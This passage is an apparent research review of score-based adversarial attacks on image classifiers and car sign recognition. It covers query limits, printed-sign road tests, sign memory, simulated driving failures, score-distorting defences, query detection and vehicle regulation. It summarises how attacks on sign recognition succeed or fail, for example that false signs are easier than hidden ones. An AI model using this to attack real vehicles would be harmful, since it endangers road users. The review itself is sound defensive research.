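Online image services are a useful comparison because they should be the easiest real targets for score-based attacks. Anyone can query them legitimately, and many return scores. Wu and colleagues checked claims that such attacks succeed over 95% of the time with fewer than 1,000 queries. They found that earlier researchers had mostly tested models on their own computers and had given the attacker advantages that a real service would not.

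Services such as Google Cloud Vision commonly receive pictures as JPEG files, which save space by discarding fine detail. If an attacker's changes are part of that detail, some of them disappear before the picture reaches the classifier. Many researchers had given themselves an advantage by skipping this step and adding the changes directly to the raw image.

Some attacks had also changed the image after it was shrunk to the classifier's input size, which assumes that the attacker knows that size and leaves far fewer pixels to search. At least one well-known attack, Bandits, sent pixel values below 0 or above 255 while estimating gradients. Ordinary image files can't contain such values, and real services reject them.

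Panebianco and colleagues designed an attack partly to withstand JPEG compression. Its images typically lost 0.15 of their confidence when compressed, compared with about 0.5 for SimBA and Square Attack. However, only 19% of its images lost less than 0.05, a slightly larger share than with Square Attack. An attacker can therefore reduce the damage from compression, but even this attack lost some of its effect in most cases.

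Wu and colleagues then ran three attacks, SimBA, Square Attack and Bandits, under more realistic conditions. Each attack could make at most 1,000 queries per image and change each pixel value by at most 5% of the full range. SimBA succeeded only about 5% of the time, both on a local model and through the online service. Square Attack and Bandits did clearly worse through the service than on a local model. The team stated the lesson in the title of a later workshop paper, *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* (2025).

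SimBA's poor result is weak evidence about live services, since the attack did equally badly on the local model. SimBA's original test allowed more queries and larger changes to the image, which probably explains most of the difference between that result and this one. The results for Square Attack and Bandits are better evidence that a realistic interface makes attacks harder.

The cloud API that Wu and colleagues attacked was DeepAPI, a service they had built themselves around three standard networks. They also measured the response times of two commercial services, Google Cloud Vision and Imagga, but did not attack them. Using their own service let them compare the same models locally and online, which they could not have done with Google's private model, but it also means that their success rates do not describe any commercial product. *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors*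 (2019) had earlier presented four attacks on commercial cloud image detectors that used only the detectors' public interfaces.

Wu and colleagues measured delays close to the one in the Tesla study. A single query took 0.45 seconds on Google Cloud Vision, 1.7 seconds on Imagga and 0.54 seconds on DeepAPI. Tests on 100 images took 120 hours in total, and the team estimated that 1,000 images could take over 50 days.

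An attacker can reduce the average time per query by sending many queries at once, because a large service spreads them over several computers. With 20 simultaneous queries, the average fell to 0.056 seconds for Google but only to 1.1 seconds for Imagga. Working on several images in parallel made the attacks on DeepAPI about five times faster overall. A car's owner doesn't have several servers to query, and would need more cars or a copy of the network to get a similar speed-up.

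Vehicle research contains errors similar to those that Wu and colleagues identified. A car may never convert its camera images to JPEG, but experiments on stored sign images, such as the one by Kumar and colleagues, skip the lens, the exposure and the car's own image processing.

### What practitioners allow

A few cars and online services are too small a sample to show how much access outsiders usually have. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) asked 271 people who work with AI in industry about this access between April and July 2023, and compared their answers with the assumptions in published attacks.

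The most common arrangement, found in 32.8% of the systems, let third parties submit inputs and see outputs but kept the training data and weights private. Another 25.1% gave outsiders no access to any of these. The conditions for a black-box attack with adversarial examples were met by 34.6% of the systems, and those for a white-box attack by only 4.1%. These figures support the view of some researchers that full access is unrealistic, at least as a description of what companies knowingly permit.

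The survey also asked how many queries an outsider could make, and about 19% of participants did not answer. The table lists the answers alongside the number of queries needed by 11 black-box attacks that *Back in Black* reviewed.

| Number of queries | Systems that allow this many | Attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | 0 |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
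| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | Not applicable |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to overstate what an attacker can do. Most published attacks need between 100 and 1,000 queries, but few companies set their query limit in that range. They tend to give either nearly unrestricted access or almost none.

An attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system that allows unlimited ones, so the mismatch is smaller than it first appears. The last three rows add up to about 24% of the systems, a substantial minority that would let an outsider make at least 1,000 queries. For the remaining systems, Grosse and colleagues recommend more research on attacks that need fewer than 100 queries, or that work without feedback from the target.

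The survey provides only weak evidence about cars. About 9% of participants, around 25 people, worked for car makers or their suppliers, and the published figures on access don't separate them from the rest. A model at a car company might also be used to inspect paintwork in a factory rather than in a vehicle. The answers also don't distinguish access to scores from access to labels. Grosse and colleagues had planned to ask whether companies withhold confidence scores, but dropped the question after early tests because it was too specific for such a varied group.

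The participants could also report only the access they knew about, and Grosse and colleagues warn that the real exposure may be higher. An engineer asked in 2018 would probably have said that outsiders could not query the Tesla rain classifier or see its output. That would have been true for nearly every owner, but the researchers who controlled their car's computer could do both.

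## Whether fooling the classifier changes what the vehicle does

Fooling a classifier endangers people on the road only if the vehicle then shows or does something wrong. In their taxonomy of system-level attacks, Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues trace "failure chains" that run from an altered input to the failure of the whole system. An attack can fail at any step in the chain.

### From a stored picture to a sign by the road

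Most attacks in the query tables make small changes to a stored image. To use one at the roadside, an attacker has to print the altered image, and neither the printer nor the camera reproduces every colour exactly. Fine detail also disappears with distance, because a more distant sign covers fewer pixels.

Printed patterns can still fool a classifier. In *The Outline of Deception* (2025), close to 80% of attempts succeeded against a sign classifier that the attacker had full access to. The success rate was similar from different viewing angles but fell with distance. The researchers printed their signs on A4 paper, so full-size signs might work from further away.

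Lighting can make an attack fail even in a simulator. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) placed a pattern on a simulated road to make driving software stop the car. The pattern worked only when they had allowed for the simulator's lighting.

Laboratory classifiers have an easier task than a car's detector, which first has to find the sign in a large scene. A pattern tuned to mislead a classifier may not affect whether the detector finds the sign.

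A car's camera also photographs the sign many times. At 30 mph the car covers the last 30 metres in a little over two seconds, and a camera running at 20 frames per second takes about 45 pictures in that time. The software could read the sign correctly in any of them.

### Three published attacks on four production cars

Wang and colleagues tested whether published attacks work on cars that people can buy. They chose three hiding attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, whose designers had shown that printed versions could transfer from one model to another. None of the designers had released their code, so the team rebuilt the attacks with the designers' advice. On the original models, the rebuilt attacks succeeded 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of the time, compared with 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8% in the original papers.

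The team prepared each of the three attacks on both of its substitute models, for a stop sign and a 25 mph sign. Only one of the four cars could read both types of sign, so there were five pairings of car and sign, and 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and substitute model.

The team tested on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons, driving past each sign three times at 5 mph, the highest speed allowed there. Every car read the unaltered signs on every run. Of the 30 attack combinations, 28 never worked and two worked all three times, a success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer to other researchers' models.

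| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

The attack with the best published record failed on every car, although its designers had reported fooling a commercial vehicle. Only two of the six patterns succeeded, both on the car that could read both stop signs and speed limit signs. That car missed the stop sign every time with those two patterns, but it read all six altered speed limit signs. Wang and colleagues don't know why its stop sign function was so weak. They suggest that the manufacturer may have tuned it to avoid false alarms, or that production cars take a long time to adopt newer model designs.

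The drop from 51.6% to 6.67% probably overstates how much protection the cars provide. The original papers mostly counted the frames in which a model missed the sign, whereas the car tests counted whole drives past it. The low speed also made the sign harder to hide. A sign that a car can read from 30 metres is in view for about 13 seconds at 5 mph, so the attack had to work for roughly six times as long as at 30 mph.

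There were also only three runs per combination, all in bright sunshine. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. The estimate assumes that every car from a brand has the same system, and it includes a fifth brand that the team did not test, so the true share may well be lower.

These results bear on score-based attacks only indirectly, because all 30 combinations were transfer attacks. An attacker who could read a car's own scores could fit the pattern to that car's model and might do much better than 6.67%. The Tesla lane study used the network's own confidence values to guide its search, and it produced road markings that steered a real car. But a score-based attacker would still have to overcome the effects of printing, distance and the car's repeated classification of the sign.

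### What a memory for signs does to success rates

Three of the four cars store a detected sign until they have passed it. An attack that hides a sign from these cars therefore has to work at every moment when they could detect and store it, while one that makes them detect a nonexistent sign has to work only once.

Wang and colleagues turned this into two measures of success. They divide the approach into m moments, each just long enough for the car to store a detection. If p₁ to pₘ are the attack's chances of working at each moment, then

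chance of hiding a sign = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ

chance of making a false sign appear = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₘ).

Suppose there are ten such moments. A hiding attack must work at all of them, so one that works 90% of the time at each moment has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of succeeding overall. An appearing attack needs to work only once, so one that works 10% of the time at each moment has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of changing what the vehicle does, even though it fools the classifier far less often.

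| Success at each moment | Number of moments | Hiding a sign | Making a false sign appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | Almost 0% | 65% |
| 50% | 5 | 3% | 97% |
| 90% | 2 | 81% | 99% |
| 90% | 5 | 59% | Almost 100% |
| 90% | 10 | 35% | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 10 | 90% | Almost 100% |

The number of chances a car has to store a sign depends on the car and its speed. Wang and colleagues found that one second was long enough for a car to store a sign, and they estimate that a sign is in view for at least two to five seconds at normal speeds. That gives the car two to five chances, or more if it needs less than a second.

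The formulas treat the moments as independent. But successive pictures show the same sticker in nearly the same light, so an attack that works at one moment will probably work at the next. If the ten results always agreed, the hiding attack would succeed on 90% of drives instead of the example's 35%, and the appearing attack on 10% instead of 65%. The true figures probably lie between these extremes, so the formulas are likely to exaggerate the effect of memory.

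The distance at which an attack works worst matters a great deal. With full access to the model, RP2 hid the sign in every frame between 25 and 30 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. Its average was 56.8%, which fell to 6.6% when Wang and colleagues applied the hiding formula. The same formula lowered SIB's average from 87.1% to 45.1% and FTE's from 47.5% to 5.2%.

These white-box results matter for the score-based attacker too. If a pattern made with full access fails at one distance, reading scores would not fix it unless the attacker also changed the search's objective. However, the designers of these attacks didn't know about the memory, and an attacker who did could concentrate on the weakest distance.

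Memory also can't fully explain why the attacks failed on the road, because the car without it read the stop sign correctly with all six patterns. Those attacks may not have transferred to that car's model.

A third kind of attack makes the car mistake one sign for another, which is the goal of most score-based attacks on classifiers. Wang and colleagues did not test this, but they describe how the car's memory might affect it. If the car keeps its first reading, the attack has to work from far away, where the sign is small. If a later reading replaces an earlier one, the attack may only need to work close to the sign.

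Some evidence from the road suggests that false signs are easier. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) drove two production cars past printed patterns that the cars should have ignored. One car displayed a 5 km/h limit and the other a "Children Crossing" sign, with an overall success rate of 97% over ten runs per scenario. These were also transfer attacks. When the team showed examples of its patterns to 121 people, only 21% took them for real signs of the intended type, compared with 90% for genuine signs.

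The 97% isn't directly comparable with the 6.67% for hiding attacks, because the two teams used different attacks and the newer one may be better. But it shows that the 6.67% doesn't apply to all attacks on commercial sign recognition.

### From a detection to the brakes

A single detection may be enough to put a false sign on the dashboard. For a false sign to make a car brake, the detection must also come early enough and, in some designs, last.

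Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, filmed printed adversarial stop signs from 45 metres down to 4 metres and measured how often standard detectors missed them. They then made a simulated car miss the sign at the same rates. The car had tracking, planning and control software, some of it from industry systems. The most effective attack succeeded 71.2% of the time against the detector alone, but none of the attacks made the simulated car run the stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph.

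The attacks worked at distances where missing the sign made no difference to the car's braking. At 30 mph, the car needed about 15 metres to brake. With one of the attacks, the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, so the software was already tracking the sign before the car needed to brake. Most of that attack's successes were further away, when the car did not yet need to brake.

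Wang, Luo and colleagues then designed attacks that accounted for the tracking and braking distance, which raised the rate of stop sign violations by around 70 percentage points. The earlier 0% therefore reflected how researchers had designed their attacks at least as much as how safe the car was, and it would be a mistake for a manufacturer to rely on it.

Distance matters for false signs too. In simulations by Ma and colleagues, earlier attacks never made the car stop, while theirs did in all ten runs. A single detection, which is enough for the memory formula, was not enough to stop the simulated car. In a road comparison, a detector recognised one of the older patterns only within about 15 metres but the new one from up to 30 metres, which would give a car much longer to react.

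Persistence was also important in *Dynamic Deception*, the simulator study of patterned clothing. When a single pedestrian stood by the road in a shirt with the adversarial pattern, the driving model detected a stop sign about 18 times per run, compared with 10 for a plain shirt, but the car did not stop in any of the ten runs. When two pedestrians each wore half of the pattern, the car stopped in five of ten runs if they walked alongside it, but never if they stood still.

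Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues conclude that false detections have to persist over time to affect the vehicle. The comparison of walking and standing supports this, but the evidence that the adversarial pattern had an effect is weak. They had hidden the pattern in a picture of a red flower. When the two walking pedestrians wore the unaltered flower, the car stopped in three of ten runs, and it stopped once when they wore plain shirts. With so few runs, the difference between five stops with the pattern and three with the unaltered flower could easily be chance.

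Other parts of the vehicle can also override the output of a misled model. Wong and colleagues attacked three publicly available driving systems in simulation. They assumed an attacker with full access to each system's image model but no knowledge of its other components. Patterns designed to stop the car still worked on all three systems.

Patterns designed to steer the car off course were much less successful. On two of the systems, they changed the model's proposed direction, but the car stayed on its route. One system had rules that overrode the proposed direction when it differed too much from a GPS route, and the attack succeeded only after the researchers switched these rules off. On the other system it failed even then, probably because of the controller that turned the proposed path into steering commands.

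The attacker in the study by Wong and colleagues had white-box access to the image model but knew too little about the rest of the system to steer the car. An attacker with every score from the model would have been in the same position, because the rules and the controller were outside the model. Wong and colleagues recommend that threat models include what an attacker knows about such components.

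### Driving models in a closed loop

In a closed-loop test, the car's actions determine what its cameras see next, so a small error can grow or disappear. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) ran such tests in the CARLA simulator on two end-to-end driving systems, Transfuser and Interfuser. Both had to complete a 1,130-metre route in heavy traffic. The attacker could not query either system, so the results are also indirect evidence about score-based attacks.

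The team simulated three kinds of interference with the camera images. The first blurred them, as sound waves might if they disturbed a camera's stabiliser. The second added coloured strips like those that electromagnetic interference can cause. The third made small pixel changes intended to make the software detect objects that were not there. Lidar and the other sensors worked normally.

The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for violations. A car that finishes the route but hits one other vehicle scores 60. The table gives the scores for the blur, for pixel changes under the smaller of two limits, and for coloured strips at the most severe of three levels.

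| Interference | Frames affected | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100 | 74.24 |
| Blur | Every frame | 0.13 | 1.47 |
| Blur | Every 4th | 18 | 26.13 |
| Blur | Every 11th | 36 | 70 |
| False objects | Every frame | 23.4 | 70 |
| False objects | Every 4th | 1.13 | 70 |
| False objects | Every 11th | 60 | 42 |
| Coloured strips | Every frame | 0.26 | 60 |
| Coloured strips | Every 4th | 100 | 12.6 |
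| Coloured strips | Every 11th | 21.6 | 100 |

Constant blur was the most damaging overall. Transfuser completed 65% of the route but had 11 collisions and ran three red lights. Interfuser completed only 9% and spent nearly half of its drive outside its lane. With clear images, both systems had driven without violations, although Interfuser drove so cautiously that it ran out of time.

The other results are irregular. With false objects, Transfuser did far worse when the attack affected every fourth frame than when it affected every frame. With coloured strips, Transfuser hardly moved when they were in every frame but had a perfect score when they were in every fourth frame. Across all tests, five of the 36 attacked runs matched or beat the result without an attack.

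Sahu and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on whether the interference covers something important at a critical moment. That is plausible, but they report one result for each setting and acknowledge that the simulator is somewhat random. The large, consistent effect of constant blur is convincing. The differences between the milder attacks may be partly noise, which only repeated runs could show.

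These tests show that an attack on the cameras alone can cause a driving system to crash, even when its other sensors work. They give less reason to worry about subtle adversarial examples, because the strongest attack visibly degraded the whole image. The false-object attack is closer to the usual score-based set-up because it keeps pixel changes small, but the attacker would need to alter the images inside the car.

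### Scores without sign classes

Neither of these driving systems is a sign classifier, and "output probabilities" means something different for software that does more than name a sign. Suppose a detector puts three overlapping boxes around a stop sign, with confidences of 0.80, 0.72 and 0.55, and discards anything below 0.50. If an attack lowers the highest score to 0.30, the detector still reports the sign because the other two boxes remain above the threshold.

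A detector can miss a stop sign because no box reaches the confidence threshold, even if "stop" still scores higher than "yield" and every other class. The margin used for classifiers doesn't describe this failure well, so query counts for classifiers don't measure how many queries it would take to hide a sign from a detector.

Some end-to-end systems do produce scores, but for possible paths rather than signs. *Off the Rails* examines four planners that score a fixed set of candidate paths and choose the highest-scoring one. Three of them have 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 candidates. In two of these, the score combines several predictions, including whether the path would cause a collision or leave the road.

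Someone who could read these scores would learn how close the planner was to choosing another path, and the gaps between scores are often small. But they wouldn't learn how the planner had interpreted a particular sign. Changing which path scores highest may also achieve little, because the second-best of thousands of paths could be almost the same as the best. In the white-box tests in *Off the Rails*, the main attack had a 100% success rate on all four planners but caused collisions in 25.8% to 50.7% of scenarios. That is still a very high collision rate, and these planners had no separate safety check on the chosen path.

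Other driving models have no obvious equivalent of a class score. The system in *Dynamic Deception* uses a language model to describe the scene in text, which other software converts into driving commands. Models that predict the movements of nearby vehicles return coordinates. Li and colleagues point out that this makes it harder to define what an attack should achieve. The reported success rate depends on how large an error the researchers count as a success.

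Queries are also less informative when the target is a moving vehicle. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) considers query-based attacks too slow for real-time driving systems. Searching offline on a recorded drive avoids the delay, but a recording doesn't respond to the car's actions. On the road, even a slight change in steering alters every later image. Scores from the recording would show how the model reacts to each altered frame, but not where the car would end up.

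## Whether withholding or disturbing the probabilities protects the vehicle

A manufacturer could try to stop a score-based attack by withholding the probabilities it relies on. It could also round them, add randomness or reshape them to mislead the attacker. Or it could leave the probabilities unchanged and watch for suspicious series of queries.

Defenses that only withhold or disturb the probabilities normally leave the winning class unchanged, because the driver or the planner needs the right answer. Label-only, transfer and white-box attacks therefore work as well as before.

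### Withholding and rounding

A car's tracking and planning software may use the classifier's confidence scores, so a manufacturer can't always delete them. It can keep them out of logs, diagnostic tools and the data that one supplier's unit sends to another, but engineers then lose evidence when they investigate why a car missed a sign.

This would stop someone who reads a log, as in the Proofpoint and Cylance cases. It would not have stopped the researchers who controlled a Tesla's driving computer and read the rain classifier's output there. Nor would any other measure that changes the scores after the classifier produces them, because someone with enough control of the computer can read them before the change.

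Rounding the probabilities is less disruptive than withholding them, but it hides less from an attacker. If the probability of "stop" falls from 0.90 to 0.88, a system that rounds to one decimal place returns 0.9 both times. If it falls to 0.84, the system returns 0.8 and the attacker sees the drop.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* asserts that a defender can "easily" stop score-based attacks by truncating the probabilities or adding noise to them. It doesn't test this, and another study contradicts the claim about noise. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, found that Square Attack still succeeded on 88% of ImageNet pictures when a defence added noise to the classifier's raw outputs. The noise also made the classifier slightly less accurate.

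### Scaling the scores at random

Dashtbani and colleagues propose multiplying all the raw outputs by one random number m, drawn afresh for each query. If p_i and p_j are the true probabilities of two classes, the reported probabilities p′_i and p′_j satisfy

p′_i / p′_j = (p_i / p_j)^m.

Because m is always positive, the order of the classes never changes, but the reported margin varies from query to query. In the earlier example, an attacker's change lowers the stop sign's true margin from 0.83 to 0.71. If m happens to be 0.5 for the first query and 2 for the second, the attacker sees the reported margin rise from 0.49 to 0.95 and discards a change that helped.

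The team tested this on 1,000 pictures each from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, allowing 10,000 queries per picture and changes of up to 5% per pixel value. On ImageNet, with m between 0.5 and 10, Square Attack's success rate fell from 100% to 59.6%, and that of the gradient-estimating attack by Ilyas and colleagues fell from 99.3% to 57.8%. When m could be as high as 1,000, the two rates were 48.5% and 56.9%.

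With that wider range, half of the draws are above 500. At those values, a class 13 times as likely as its nearest rival has a reported probability of practically 1, and so do many classes that are only slightly ahead. The defence therefore works largely by withholding the scores, and it gives the user a label with false certainty.

The usual measure of this harm is calibration error, the average gap between a classifier's confidence and how often it is right. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 2.7% to 4.0% with the narrower range and 4.5% with the wider one. The network was right about 95% of the time, so these averages probably understate the harm on ambiguous images, such as a distant sign half hidden by a branch. A planner should not receive the scaled scores. A manufacturer could send it the original scores and scale only the copy that leaves the perception software.

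The Square Attacks that still succeeded on ImageNet were also quick, averaging 14 queries with the wider range, compared with 74 without the defence. Random scaling probably stopped the attacks that needed the probabilities to guide a long search, but it didn't repair the classifier, which almost any strong pattern could still fool on some pictures.

### Reshaping the scores

*Dashed Line Defense* changes the margin by a fixed rule instead of at random. The rule applies to the margin between raw outputs, which can be much larger than 1. It divides the possible margins into intervals of length τ, and within each interval it switches back and forth between two formulas in narrow bands. If L is the true margin, b the bottom of its interval and h a constant between 0 and 1, the reported margin is one of

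upper line: b + hτ + (1 − h)(L − b)

lower line: b + hτ − h(L − b).

A smaller true margin gives a smaller reported margin on the upper line, as an attacker would expect, but a larger one on the lower line. The table uses the experiments' settings, τ = 6 and h = 0.3, but the line was chosen for illustration.

| True margin | Line | Reported margin | What the attacker concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
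| 5 | Upper | 5.3 | Starting point |
| 4 | Lower | 0.6 | Great progress, so keep the change |
| 3 | Lower | 0.9 | Worse than 0.6, so discard the change |
| 2 | Upper | 3.2 | Much worse, so discard the change |

The attacker is now stuck at a true margin of 4, although both later changes would have helped the attack. The defence also distorts the confidence reported to legitimate users. With only two classes, a raw margin of 4 corresponds to 98% confidence, but the reported margin of 0.6 corresponds to 65%. A larger τ strengthens the defence but increases the possible distortion.

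The experiments tested only Square Attack, with up to 2,500 queries per picture, on three ImageNet networks and 1,000 pictures that each network classified correctly. The attack reduced accuracy to between 1.6% and 15.1% for the undefended networks and to between 72.3% and 91.0% for the defended ones.

*Dashed Line Defense* also includes a proof about a randomised version of the rule. The proof applies to an ordinary attacker with unlimited queries, provided the true margin starts at τ or more and no single step changes it by more than a small amount ε. If the rule uses the upper line with probability p, the attacker's chance of success is at most p raised to the power (τ − ε)/ε, with the exponent rounded down. With τ = 6, ε = 0.5 and p = 0.5, this limit is about 1 in 2,000. In the experiments, attacks on the randomised version succeeded between 10% and 30% of the time, so many of them must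 have broken the proof's conditions, most likely by making large changes or starting from a small margin.

Gradient Confusion, the defence in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, targets the gradient that an attacker would estimate from the scores. For each query, the defender uses the model's weights to compute the true gradient of the margin, then looks for slightly different probabilities whose apparent gradient points as far from the true one as possible. The defender keeps the predicted class the same and limits the total change to the probabilities.

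According to a theorem, an attacker who uses random search with very small steps misjudges at least θ/180 of them, where θ is the angle in degrees between the two gradients. At 90 degrees, that is at least half of all steps, which is no better than chance.

The measured angles were smaller, averaging 25 to 28 degrees over the first 100 steps of Square Attack on ten CIFAR-10 pictures. Angles of this size guarantee errors in only about 15% of very small steps. An attacker following a gradient 27 degrees off course would still make about 89% as much progress per step as one following the true gradient. The angle may therefore explain only part of the defence's success.

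On CIFAR-10, with at most 1,000 queries per picture, Gradient Confusion reduced Square Attack's success rate from 99.4% to 30.7%. It reduced the success rate of SignHunter, an attack that works out only the signs of the slopes, from 99.0% to 14.5%. The results on ImageNet were more mixed. On ViT-B/16, a newer type of image network, Gradient Confusion reduced Square Attack's success rate from 97.9% to 33.8%, but an older defence called AAA reduced it to 26.7%.

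Gradient Confusion distorts the scores more than the other defences do. On ImageNet, the absolute changes to the probabilities added up to 0.58 on average, compared with 0.11 to 0.33 for the others. A change of that size could turn the stop sign's 0.90 and 0.07 into 0.61 and 0.36. The average exceeds the method's limit of 0.5, perhaps because a later step rescales the probabilities. Gradient Confusion also adds about 15% to the time per picture, which matters more in a moving car than in an online service. Random scaling and *Dashed Line Defense* add almost no time.

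### When the attacker knows of the defence

A defence that works only against attackers who don't know about it may not last. AAA, published in 2022, bends the scores into a smooth wave. In 2026 two teams showed that it does not withstand attackers who know about it, contrary to what its designers believed. Dashtbani and colleagues found that an attack adapted to AAA succeeded 81.4% of the time on CIFAR-10, compared with 45.8% for the ordinary attack. In *Dashed Line Defense*, a similar adaptation reduced the accuracy of an AAA-protected ImageNet network from 61.7% to 41.5%.

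The table gives Square Attack's success rates against the three newer defences. An adapted attack accounts for possible interference with the scores. The studies used different networks and query limits, so the rows can't be used to rank the defences.

| Defence | Pictures and network | Query limit | No defence | Ordinary attack | Most successful adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dashed Line Defense* | ImageNet, WideResNet-50 | 2,500 | 98.4% | 27.7% | 39.1% |
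| Random scaling, m up to 10 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 10,000 | 100% | 59.9% | 55.5% |
| Random scaling, m up to 1,000 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 10,000 | 100% | 43.1% | 42.5% |
| Gradient Confusion | ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 1,000 | 97.9% | 33.8% | 30.1% |

In three of the four rows, the adapted attack did slightly worse than the ordinary one. This is fairly encouraging for random scaling, because the adapted attack was a sensible response to randomness and still gained nothing within 10,000 queries. However, Dashtbani and colleagues accept that an attacker with enough queries could cancel the randomness.

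The result for Gradient Confusion is less reassuring. Its designers tested it against two adapted attacks, but one was meant for randomised defences and the other for AAA, a different defence. Gradient Confusion is not randomised, and nobody has yet reported testing it against an attack designed to defeat it.

*Dashed Line Defense* tests its method against three adapted attacks. The most successful one left WideResNet-50 with 60.9% accuracy with the defense and 58.1% without it. That attack evidently gained little from accurate scores, and it still fooled the defended network on about two pictures in five. This is further evidence that hiding the scores leaves much of the classifier's weakness in place.

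There is little independent comparison of these defenses. Random scaling and Gradient Confusion come from the same university department and share an author, and neither team tested *Dashed Line Defense*. All three sets of experiments used stored photographs, and none involved road signs or a camera.

### Watching the queries instead

A defender can also look at the sequence of queries. *Enhancing Stateful Detection* describes a two-stage detector. The first stage compares random patches of each new picture with patches of earlier ones and groups pictures that are nearly the same. The second looks at how the score of one class changes across the group. An attacker bases each query on the answers to earlier ones, so the scores tend to drift, and the Ljung–Box statistical test checks whether each score depends on those before it.

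Unlike the score defences, this detector can also catch label-only attackers. The defender always has the scores, even when the attacker sees only labels. The detector's designers consider label-only attacks the most realistic threat, and such attacks need many similar queries, which give a detector ample evidence.

The researchers mixed the first 50 queries of each attack with 5,000 unrelated pictures and 2,000 stills from video cameras. They tested Boundary Attack, two versions of HopSkipJump, Square Attack and SimBA. On ImageNet, the detector caught nearly all the attack queries with a false-alarm rate of 6%. An earlier detector, Blacklight, caught 91% with a false-alarm rate of 42%, mostly because it flagged the camera stills as attacks. The paper defines the false-alarm rate in two ways, so the 6% could be a share of the harmless queries or of the flagged ones.

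Detection took about 45 queries on ImageNet. That is early enough to interrupt most label-only attacks, but too late to stop a Square Attack that succeeds with its starting pattern or a transfer attack that needs three queries. It also can't detect a white-box attacker working on a private copy, who sends no queries.

The method is a reasonable fit for a manufacturer's cloud service, because the company sees every query and can block an account, although it would sometimes block legitimate users too. On a vehicle, the method could flag normal driving as an attack. It assumes that the scores of harmless pictures don't follow a trend, and it raised no false alarms in tests with successive stills from video cameras. But a car approaching a stop sign takes dozens of similar pictures as the sign grows larger in the frame, and the score for "stop" probably rises from one to the next.

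The paper assumes that the defender receives every query, which may not hold for a parked car. If an owner submits pictures directly to the car's computer, the manufacturer finds out only if the car records the queries and sends the record back, and an owner who controls the computer may be able to prevent both. If someone instead drives past an altered sign every few minutes, the record is hard to distinguish from that of a commute.

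### What the rules require

Vehicle rules deal with access to the car's computer much more directly than with altered signs. *UN Regulation No. 155* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) sets the cybersecurity conditions for approving a type of vehicle in countries that apply it. The manufacturer must assess the risks, add proportionate protections and test them.

The threats listed in an annex to the regulation include attacks that use diagnostic access, for example through a device plugged into the car's diagnostic port. For these, the regulation requires that "security controls shall be applied to external interfaces". Another entry covers leftovers from development, such as debug ports and developer passwords, which could expose a classifier's scores. The regulation doesn't mention scores or require manufacturers to close the diagnostic port. It also doesn't affect other laws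 on access by authorised parties, so a manufacturer can't use it as a reason to ignore a repairer's legal right to vehicle data.

No entry in the annex mentions altered images or machine learning. The entries closest to adversarial examples cover interference with sensors and manipulation of the information a sensor collects, and the example given is a magnet held against a gearbox sensor. But the manufacturer must also consider "any other relevant risk", and after the published attacks on sign recognition, it would struggle to argue that an altered sign is irrelevant. A 2022 UN workshop, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155*, concluded that the annex should not become a checklist.

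The regulation is also relevant to query detection because it requires manufacturers to keep monitoring vehicles after sale and to be able to detect attacks from vehicle data and logs, while respecting the privacy of owners and drivers. They must also provide data for investigating attacks. Removing all scores from the logs to keep them from attackers could make those investigations harder, so encrypting the logs may be a better compromise.

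The Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK's approval authority, says in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that the requirements of Regulation 155 closely match ISO/SAE 21434, an industry standard for vehicle cybersecurity. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. Neither document is law in itself, but a regulator or customer may expect a manufacturer to follow it.

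Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is more explicit. It requires high-risk AI systems to have appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and it lists adversarial examples among the attacks that providers must address where appropriate. However, it doesn't apply directly to type-approved cars. The Act lists the EU's vehicle approval laws in Section B of Annex I. Under the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, only a few articles apply to high-risk systems in products covered by that section, and Article 15 is not one of them.

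Article 15 can still influence vehicle rules indirectly. The European Commission's *Article 109* adds a paragraph to the part of an EU vehicle safety law that deals with automated vehicles. When the Commission adopts detailed rules under that part for AI systems that are safety components, it must take "into account" the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include Article 15. The Commission could turn this into a specific test against altered signs or a much more general requirement. A system that only displays the speed limit to a human driver may fall outside such rules.
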